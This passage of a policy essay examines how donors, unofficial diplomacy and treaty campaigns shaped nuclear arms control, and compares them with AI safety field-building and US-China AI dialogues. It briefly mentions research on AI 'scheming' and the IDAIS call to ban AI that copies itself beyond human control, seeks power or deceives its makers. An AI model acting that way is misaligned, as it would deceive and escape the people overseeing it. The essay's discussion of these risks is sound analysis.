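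Several of the experts later ran the programme they had proposed, much as Haas's theory would predict. Carter took charge of it as an assistant secretary of defence under President Clinton. Perry became Secretary of Defense in 1994, and Carter took the same post in 2015. Laura Holgate, who had worked on the Harvard study, became the Pentagon official for cooperative threat reduction and later a White House adviser on weapons of mass destruction, according to the US Department of War.

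### How much credit the foundations deserve

Soskis compares the failed amendment to the control in an experiment. Congress would not accept one plan to help secure Soviet weapons, but accepted a similar one less than two weeks later, after senators heard Carter's briefing. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate change so abruptly.

But other things had changed besides the briefing. A leading Republican now supported the plan, its sponsors had made it look less like foreign aid, and Congress was about to go home for the year. There was also no earlier vote to compare with the 86 to 8 result. Soskis writes that several senators had voted against the Nunn-Aspin amendment, but the accounts he collected describe its sponsors withdrawing it.

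Philanthropic funding also preceded the first attempt, since Nunn already belonged to the Carnegie-backed network when the amendment failed. The comparison is therefore some evidence that Carter's briefing had an effect, but it cannot isolate the effect of the decade of grants behind the briefing. Carter and Perry also had university posts, and Soskis could not establish whether they would have done some of the research without foundation money.

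Nunn had the basic idea before he saw the Harvard study. He had been calling for such help since his visit to Moscow, and his aides and Lugar's were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived. Soviet visitors had also warned of the danger. In late October, Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the money and facilities to store and dismantle its warheads, and asked for help.

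Kutchesfahani's *Politics and the Bomb* applies Haas's theory to the case. One American expert, quoted in Kutchesfahani's earlier doctoral thesis and again by Soskis, said that none of it would have happened without Russian involvement. Yet Mikhailov's warning came about three weeks before the first amendment failed, so it was not enough by itself.

Much of the evidence comes from participants and the foundations, and their accounts are not always reliable. Benedict says that MacArthur-supported experts began discussing cooperative security with Nunn and Lugar at a gathering "around 1992", but Bush had already signed the act by then.

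Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. The evidence supports this modest claim. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved two weeks after Bush signed the act, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries. If the bill had failed in November, its sponsors would have had to start again in the new year. Lugar reported that the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads by the end of 2009. The foundations can claim some credit for the work starting earlier, but much of it would probably have happened anyway.

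The value of an earlier start depends on what the programme achieved. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, written early in the programme, complained that it had become a Pentagon bureaucracy and was paying for officers' housing while doing little to stop proliferation. But by the end of the 1990s, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had dismantled or returned to Russia all the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

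### Building a field for AI

The study of AI governance also began in universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which operated at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, housed the research group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that funds research in many subjects, awarded £10 million for a centre at Cambridge on the future of intelligence.

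Coefficient Giving soon became the main funder. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million to start the computer scientist Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works mostly on technical safety. In 2019 it made its largest early grant for policy research, $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington. That grant was larger than what all private donors together gave to nuclear work in a typical year. The Georgetown centre's first director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021, as Carter and Perry had moved to the Pentagon.

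Training programmes prepare people to work in these organisations. The Centre for the Governance of AI takes fellows for a few months at a time, BlueDot Impact runs online courses, and other programmes place fellows in government offices. Among programmes with available figures, demand has grown fastest on the technical side. By late 2025, applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

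Transformer, an online publication about AI, also explains why so much safety research has moved out of universities. Academic publishing is slow, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Federal agencies have shown little interest in research on alignment, or making AI act according to human values. Nonprofits could move faster, but they needed donors, and most willing donors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

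### Whether the field asks too few questions

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is an early and detailed study of the people this money brought together. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, people concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and people who give great moral weight to the far future have merged into one epistemic community. They examine how it recruits and produces knowledge in four settings: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

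Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who reads about superintelligence in a university club, chooses a career to reduce the risk, joins an AI company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. This student learns both moral convictions and technical claims from the same people. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand how the community combines them before they can evaluate its claims.

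Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared values, so finding them in AI safety does not show that its members are wrong. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the rival "AI ethics" community, which emphasises harms that AI already causes. They therefore cannot show that AI safety is the more closed community.

Closure would be a problem if it protected mistakes from correction, and there is some reason to worry that it does. Transformer reports that even people who work professionally on alignment must win the trust of existing members to join one of the field's main forums. The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Haas doubted that outsiders could evaluate an epistemic community's own tests of truth,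 and doing so must be harder if they cannot join the discussion.

Some researchers see the effects in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Transformer quotes a group who compare these studies to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors, already convinced that very powerful AI might be near, wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. These critics take the danger seriously and want more rigorous experiments.

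*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues with a code of practice. Researchers would document their work, disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, and share their materials publicly. This would help outsiders check the community's answers but would do little to raise questions the community had not asked.

Critics had already complained that the field left out some questions. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that a technical agenda could not deal with the dangers of AI unless researchers also studied the society around it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. By that definition, work on biased algorithms, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power belongs to the field, though its members often treat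 such work as marginal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety and ethics research as separate silos and effective altruism as a heavy influence on the direction of safety research.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers. It found research on a wide range of risks throughout an AI system's life, and concluded that the field is much broader than its association with human extinction suggests. But many of the researchers whom Ahmed and colleagues describe publish on forums or post papers online without waiting for peer review, so the review would miss much of what they write.

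If the field is narrow, the cause may be the relative cost of different kinds of research rather than any funder's intention. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A donor with no opinions about AI could therefore still end up funding many experiments on models and few on people. The paper urges funders to allow for this difference, and criticises existing fellowships for reflecting the field's "methodological insularity".

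Donors' preferences probably also matter. A funder that supplies most of a field's money, as Coefficient did for AI safety in 2025, can discourage research on a topic without forbidding it, because applicants can guess what it would rather fund. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, partly blames grantmakers for a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. He thinks this research is misguided, though others in the field disagree. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Hendrycks's complaint, so it does fund some criticism of its own influence.

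Defenders of these donors can reply that hardly anyone else was funding the field. This is a good defence for the early years, since most academics considered alignment "very fringe", as Krueger puts it. Without the donors, the field would have been smaller, and there is little reason to think it would have been broader. The defence was never complete for governance, which also had the Leverhulme grant, and it has weakened since then. Foundations concerned with civil rights and social policy have promised money of their own, and the British government's AI institute now has its own programme for alignment research.

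The new money also makes any one funder's narrowness less harmful, provided that officials listen to more than one group of experts, which they may not do in a hurry. Carter's study influenced the Senate partly because it was finished when senators had only days to decide. After the release of ChatGPT, policymakers in America and Europe looked to the AI safety community for solutions, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Donors who fund experts in advance help decide whose advice is available in an emergency, and therefore which questions officials hear about first.

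MacArthur's support for journalists, activists and lesser-known scholars was one way to keep a field open before such a moment came, but it did not work completely. Benedict now thinks nuclear specialists paid too much attention to the weapons and too little to the tensions between the people who control them.

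## Unofficial talks between rival states

Donors who pay to train experts at home also pay for them to meet experts from hostile countries. Carnegie's meetings of American and Soviet scholars in the 1980s were track-two diplomacy, unofficial talks between influential people from rival states who do not speak for their governments. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981, when such meetings were already decades old.

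Official negotiation is called track one, and unofficial talks are called track two. In track 1.5, which falls between them, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). NTI cites a Chinese-American dialogue on nuclear strategy that two American think tanks ran in turn from 2004 to 2019. In practice the categories overlap. Peter Jones writes in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that participants range from people with no official ties, through people very close to their governments, to officials who claim to be speaking only for themselves.

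### How the talks could change policy

Supporters of these meetings often praise them for building trust and finding common ground. Founders Pledge's *Theories of change for Track II diplomacy* argues that supporters rarely explain how trust or common ground changes what a state does.

Rival states may use unofficial talks partly because they are deniable. A professor can suggest a concession without committing anyone to it, whereas the same suggestion from a diplomat would be an offer. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described such a case in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). China had cut off military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used unofficial dialogues to suggest what renewed talks might cover and how senior the participants should be, then negotiated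 the details through formal channels. In 2023, Biden and President Xi agreed to resume the talks.

Scientists can also settle technical questions. If advisers on both sides agree that instruments can detect a certain kind of weapons test, their governments have one less thing to argue about. Participants who meet repeatedly learn whose word they can trust. They can also be franker than diplomats because, as the China technology specialist Samm Sacks told NPR, they do not have to produce an agreed public text. But these talks affect policy only if participants can reach policymakers.

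Unofficial talks can also do harm. George Shultz, Secretary of State under President Reagan, worried that they would confuse other countries about the American position, according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015). A government may mistake a professor's suggestion for a coming concession and wait for an offer that is never made.

### Pugwash and the test ban

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories warned of nuclear war and called for a conference of scientists. The financier Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for one in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In July 1957, 22 scientists met there, including three from the Soviet Union. Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat turned the meeting into a permanent series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World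 Affairs, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

Participants attended as individuals and mostly spoke off the record. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) credits this approach with opening channels to the highest levels of government. Eaton, however, publicly attacked American Cold War policy, which gave officials in Washington a reason to distrust a meeting he had paid for.

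Pugwash's supporters often cite its work on a nuclear test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban since the 1950s, but could not agree on how to detect secret tests underground, where a small explosion can look like an earthquake. The Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed "black boxes" of instruments that would record tremors without inspectors present. British Pugwash (2025) says that this meeting and the discussions after it influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

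Pugwash's proposal for "black boxes", or automatic seismic stations, probably reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In December 1962 he offered to accept three of these stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments disagreed about how many inspections to allow, so they gave up on banning underground tests. The 1963 treaty covers only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which could be detected without the black boxes. Pugwash's best-known contribution was therefore to the ban on underground tests, which failed. In the late 1980s, American and Soviet scientists used private money to set up seismic stations near each other's test sites.

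The conferences may have influenced the treaty less directly, by persuading Soviet leaders that a ban was worth having. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that scientists and other activists who worked across borders changed Soviet policy. Physics Today's review finds the argument powerful and praises the book's detailed account of how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban developed. The reviewer also warns that crediting such movements with changing Soviet policy risks accusations of revisionism, since officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. Khrushchev and President Kennedy also had other reasons to sign. Radioactive fallout had alarmed people in many countries, and the two leaders had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962.

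### The treaty on missile defence

Pugwash more plausibly influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. The argument for such limits is that if one country can shoot down some of its rival's missiles, the rival has a reason to build more. In a crisis, the defended country might also be tempted to strike first, hoping that its defences could stop the few missiles that survived.

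When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued at a summit in June 1967 that missile defences would be counterproductive, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument. Five years later his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defences. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in a presentation for Pugwash (2025), attributes the change to a Soviet-American group that met after Pugwash conferences between 1961 and 1975. Its chairmen were Paul Doty, an American biochemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel says that the Americans convinced their Soviet colleagues, who then convinced their leaders.

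Local politics played a larger part on the American side. The US Army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Residents objected, and von Hippel says Congress only then started listening to scientists who thought the system was too easy to defeat. President Nixon eventually traded the system away for limits on the Soviet one.

Soviet leaders might also have changed their minds without the scientists. McNamara had officially given them the same argument, and a treaty would stop the United States from building a better system than theirs. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines Evangelista's evidence claim by claim. Its author thinks the discussions, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators propose broad limits and want a deal, but were not necessary for the treaty. The essay still treats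 the case as a major success for track two. A reader objected that this was inconsistent, but a meeting that made such an important treaty somewhat more likely could have been well worth its cost. Still, the case does not prove that unofficial talks produced the treaty.

Other assessments of Pugwash's influence vary. A literature review that Coefficient Giving commissioned from the Urban Institute, an American think tank, found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an entry on the same forum. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who wrote a history of Pugwash's recent decades, refer to its "modest impact on world politics". The historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, borrow Evangelista's image of a "crowded stage" on which such groups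 were only some of the actors.

Millionshchikov himself gave Pugwash more credit. In a draft report for the leaders of the Soviet Academy in September 1972, he credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This evidence is unusual because it comes from inside the Soviet system and was not written for a Western audience. But Millionshchikov was reporting on his own work to the institution that backed it, so he had much the same incentive to claim success as a grantee reporting to a foundation.

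### Delegates whom the state approved

Soviet scientists needed state permission to travel to conferences, so critics could reasonably question whether the Soviet delegates at Pugwash really took part as individuals rather than as representatives of their government.

State approval defeats the purpose of a meeting if delegates may only repeat the official position, because the other side learns nothing it could not have read in *Pravda* and nobody can explore a compromise. Approval does more damage if the delegates' real task is to collect information or to obtain a joint declaration that criticises only one government.

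A delegate whom the state trusts can take an argument to its leaders. Evangelista has argued that a centralised state gives outsiders few opportunities to influence policy, but can change policy quickly once they persuade its leaders. A dissident would have spoken more freely than a Soviet delegate such as Millionshchikov, but could not have briefed the Soviet leadership. Even an insider could fail to persuade the leadership, as Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, did when he wrote in July 1967 urging it to accept the American proposal on missile defence.

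Soviet delegates to Pugwash, though approved by their government, seem to have gone home and argued for limits on missile defence that it had rejected. Kosygin's refusal of such limits in 1967 makes the later Soviet change of position useful evidence about the talks' influence. If Soviet leaders had already favoured limits, their scientists' agreement at Pugwash would have been very weak evidence of that influence.

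### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists who worry about AI have followed a similar model. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, developed it with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. The Forum was a project of FAR.AI until it became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

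The main IDAIS web page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists hosts and partners but no donors. The most visible philanthropic link is to the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen. The institute was a partner in the third meeting, which took place in a Venice building that Berggruen owns, according to a press report republished by Portside.

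Each meeting ended with a public statement, so the dialogues are less secretive than most track-two talks.

| Meeting | What the signers asked for | Who heard it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI | No separate briefing described |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself without human control, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
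| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification | Policymakers, with the former Irish president Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests and monitoring, global limits that an international body would help verify, and systems that are safe by design | Senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

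The scientists' requests became more concrete. In Beijing they listed what AI systems should never do. According to *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, they proposed in Venice that developers be required to show their own governments that a system would not do these things, and suggested that countries could deny market access to those that did not comply. By Shanghai they wanted the limits to be verifiable across borders. Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, argues in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026) that verification is a good subject for rivals to work on together, because doing so carries little risk and no agreement between them could last without it.

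Yao, Bengio, Russell and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four statements. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed the last three. A few people from AI companies also signed, including the chief executive of China's Zhipu AI, who signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher from Anthropic, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the four, although any limits would have to bind both companies.

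The Chinese participants had closer ties to their state than most of the Westerners did. Some came from institutes that receive state funding and advise the government, as Portside notes. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister. As with Pugwash, these ties probably limit what participants can say, but they also provide access. IDAIS describes briefings for senior Chinese officials after two of the meetings, but none for American officials. This suggests that the dialogues have better access to decision makers in Beijing than in Washington.

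There is little evidence that access has led to influence. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports Zhang's statement that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a source in making policy. But he helped convene the dialogues, and he named no policy. The organisers also report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials showed enthusiasm in Beijing. Officials can show enthusiasm without committing to anything, and no government has adopted the scientists' list as binding limits.

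The Safe AI Forum planned a fifth dialogue for early 2026. Many of the same people met in Singapore that May to discuss research priorities, and the meeting led to a report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The report's steering committee included Yao, Bengio, Russell, Zhang and an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The official's presence makes the exchange closer to track 1.5.

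### Human control of nuclear weapons

Other nonprofits hold quieter talks between American and Chinese participants. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes AI in a dialogue on economics, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs several dialogues. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from Carnegie Corporation, convenes track-two meetings, according to his biography in Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the technology policy specialist R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a dialogue about AI and national security.

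Participants in these talks claim one prominent success. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said so before. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject.

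Some evidence supports this. The US and Chinese governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these probably did not cover nuclear decisions, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). If so, the statement on human control of nuclear arms must have been prepared some other way.

The agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons may not have come from track-two talks. A year earlier, experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) had called nuclear command an ideal subject for agreement because nobody wants AI to control nuclear weapons. One of them, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, said the White House was already interested in raising it with China. The United States had also made a similar commitment on its own in 2022. Biden's officials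 therefore had the idea, a reason to pursue it and diplomats who could do so, and Beijing gave up little by agreeing.

Any account of the agreement has to explain why China agreed in 2024 and not earlier. Unofficial talks could have helped by reassuring Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap, or by finding wording both sides could accept. Shanahan was in a position to see this happen, but "only possible" is a much stronger claim than the public evidence supports.

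The statement was also a modest achievement, because it neither defined human control nor provided a way to check it. Eighteen months later, a reference to human control of nuclear weapons was dropped from the draft text at the NPT review conference, so the two presidents' agreement had not yet become a commitment all the treaty's members would endorse.

### Official talks resume

The Geneva talks of 2024 achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, recalls from his time as an American diplomat that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes. Unofficial talks before Geneva could have revealed that the two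 sides expected different things, and at much lower cost.

When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. Prominent Chinese experts had been asking for this. According to *China, US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences used an appearance at Davos in January to ask for official talks, and Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Over the summer, Sacks attended several unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that she found "very substantive".

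Official contacts then increased. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that at a summit in Washington days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

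The same day, Trump said that he opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is compatible with a channel between two governments, but not with the international body that the IDAIS scientists want.

Nobody has shown publicly that unofficial talks produced any of these agreements. Both governments had their own reasons to reach them, including alarm at what the newest systems could do. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the Center for Strategic and International Studies' dialogue, told NPR that such talks can buy time and prepare the ground but cannot replace political leadership. The older Chinese-American nuclear dialogue supports his point, since it ran for 15 years and China still refuses to negotiate limits on its arsenal.

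### What would show that the talks worked

Organisers can easily show that a dialogue took place and that important people came. To show that it changed policy, they would need a dated record of an idea from before either government adopted it, evidence that the government had previously thought otherwise, and some trace of how the idea reached officials, such as a briefing note. The public evidence for the human-control statement falls short on timing, because the White House was already interested in the subject by 2023. Shanahan's claim would be much stronger if participants released notes from earlier meetings showing that Chinese experts first resisted the idea and later took it back to China.

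Officials who used an unofficial channel give more useful testimony about it than the people who ran it. Beran's account of the military talks is valuable for this reason, although she is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which organises such dialogues. If a Chinese official independently described the same sequence of events, that would largely confirm her account.

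Some successes would leave little public trace. For example, participants might learn that the other side will never accept a demand, and their government might then quietly drop it. Confidentiality lets people speak freely, but it also hides the evidence from donors. Historians could study the Soviet side of Pugwash properly only after the archives began to open. A donor who cannot wait that long could ask organisers to deposit a sealed list of proposals before each round of official talks, then pay an outside researcher to compare the list with what the governments agreed and to interview negotiators from both countries separately.

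## Campaigns for treaties and bans

Unofficial talks depend on people whom governments already trust. Campaigners rarely have that access, so they argue in public and often try to persuade friendly governments before hostile ones. Political scientists call them norm entrepreneurs, meaning people or organisations that try to convince states that some conduct is required or unacceptable.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how such campaigns succeed. One of its examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the Battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. At the time, armies could treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to treat them as neutral, and the first Geneva Convention made this a rule.

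In this model, campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point, and others follow with little pressure from their own citizens because their leaders want to look legitimate, fit in or win respect. Eventually people stop debating the norm. For example, about twenty countries gave women the vote in the eight decades before 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next two decades.

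Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm's tipping point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted it. Some of these must be "critical states", whose refusal would compromise the norm's purpose. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Britain and France, which produced the mines, began supporting the ban that summer. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December, but the United States did not.

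Campaigners against a weapon often rely on stigmatisation: they try to get most states to treat the weapon as disgraceful before its owners agree. They hope that some owners will eventually give it up rather than remain outcasts. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty*, point out that the stigma has to fall on the owners as well as the weapon, because only the owners can change their behaviour. Stigma also works only on a state that partly agrees the weapon is disgraceful, so it will not shame a government that thinks its nuclear arsenal earns it respect.

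### The World Court Project

In 1987 Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in Christchurch, New Zealand, began urging governments to ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, whether nuclear weapons were legal. Private citizens cannot ask the court for advice, but the UN General Assembly and some UN agencies can.

Three international associations took up the idea in 1992 as the World Court Project: the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the International Peace Bureau and the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms. The project relied heavily on volunteers, who lobbied diplomats and collected more than three million "declarations of public conscience". The phrase refers to an old clause in the laws of war, under which "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does.

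In May 1993, the World Health Organization's assembly sent the International Court of Justice a question about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France lobbied against a second request, but in December 1994 the UN General Assembly voted by 78 to 43 to ask the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Most of the votes in favor came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries.

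On 8 July 1996, the court declined to answer the health agency's question, which it considered outside the agency's work, but answered the General Assembly's. It said that threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the laws of war, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the court's president adopted it with his casting vote. Three of the seven opponents objected because they thought the weapons illegal in every circumstance, so ten of the fourteen judges considered their use at least generally illegal. All fourteen agreed that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament.

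Advisory opinions are not binding, and nuclear-armed states could argue that they kept their weapons for the extreme case the court had left open. None of them changed its policy. In 1999 a judge in a local Scottish court relied partly on the opinion to acquit three women who had damaged a floating laboratory used by Britain's nuclear submarine programme. Scotland's High Court ruled in 2001 that the judge had been wrong about the law.

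In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the ICJ to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six did not accept the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed all three in 2016, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

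The UN General Assembly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal in 1961, but in the next three decades it never asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on the question. The campaigners therefore probably deserve much of the credit for the eventual request. There is little sign that the court's answer affected nuclear arsenals.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

The doctors' association from the World Court Project helped found the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in 2007, with partners including the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. According to Sauer and Reveraert, the 2005 NPT review conference had disappointed these groups, and they wanted to copy the campaign against landmines. Hundreds of organisations joined them.

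ICAN had a budget of only about $1 million a year when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. It used money from private donors, the European Union and several governments, including Norway and Switzerland, to put pressure on other governments.

Campaigners and sympathetic governments moved the discussion from military strategy to the people a nuclear explosion would kill and injure. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on this subject in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. The United States and Britain attended only the Vienna conference, and France, Russia, Israel and North Korea attended none. In late 2016 the UN General Assembly decided to open negotiations on a ban.

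On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the finished treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, cast the one vote against it, and no nuclear-armed state attended. Norway had hosted the first conference and helped fund ICAN, but it also stayed away because it is a NATO member and relies on American nuclear protection.

ICAN was only one cause of the treaty, which Wunderlich's *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* traces to more than fifty years of dispute over disarmament under the NPT. Many governments already resented the slow progress, and ICAN gave them a goal they could reach without the nuclear-armed states' consent. Its campaigners knew that such a treaty could not disarm anyone directly. In Just Security's *How We Persuaded 122 Countries to Ban Nuclear Weapons*, they explain that they cared less about inspections and sanctions than about stigmatizing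 states that keep or defend the weapons.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect on 22 January 2021. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons. It has 75 members, and 26 more states have signed but not ratified it, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together, these states make up a majority of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

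The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons, presided. In a joint declaration, delegates attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on all other states to join the treaty (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki also sees progress on how to verify disarmament (*核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, "From prohibition to abolition of nuclear weapons", 2026).

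The conference adopted its declaration and nine decisions by consensus, which the NPT's members had failed to reach in May. Consensus was much easier because no nuclear-armed state took part. Even Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, had decided not to attend.

### Whether the ban has changed anything

Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, finds that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has not led to any disarmament, and that much of the commitment to it comes from states in regions that had already banned nuclear weapons. The French defence researcher Tiphaine de Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, notes that the treaty binds only its members, all of which had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN)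 nevertheless describes the weapons as outlawed.

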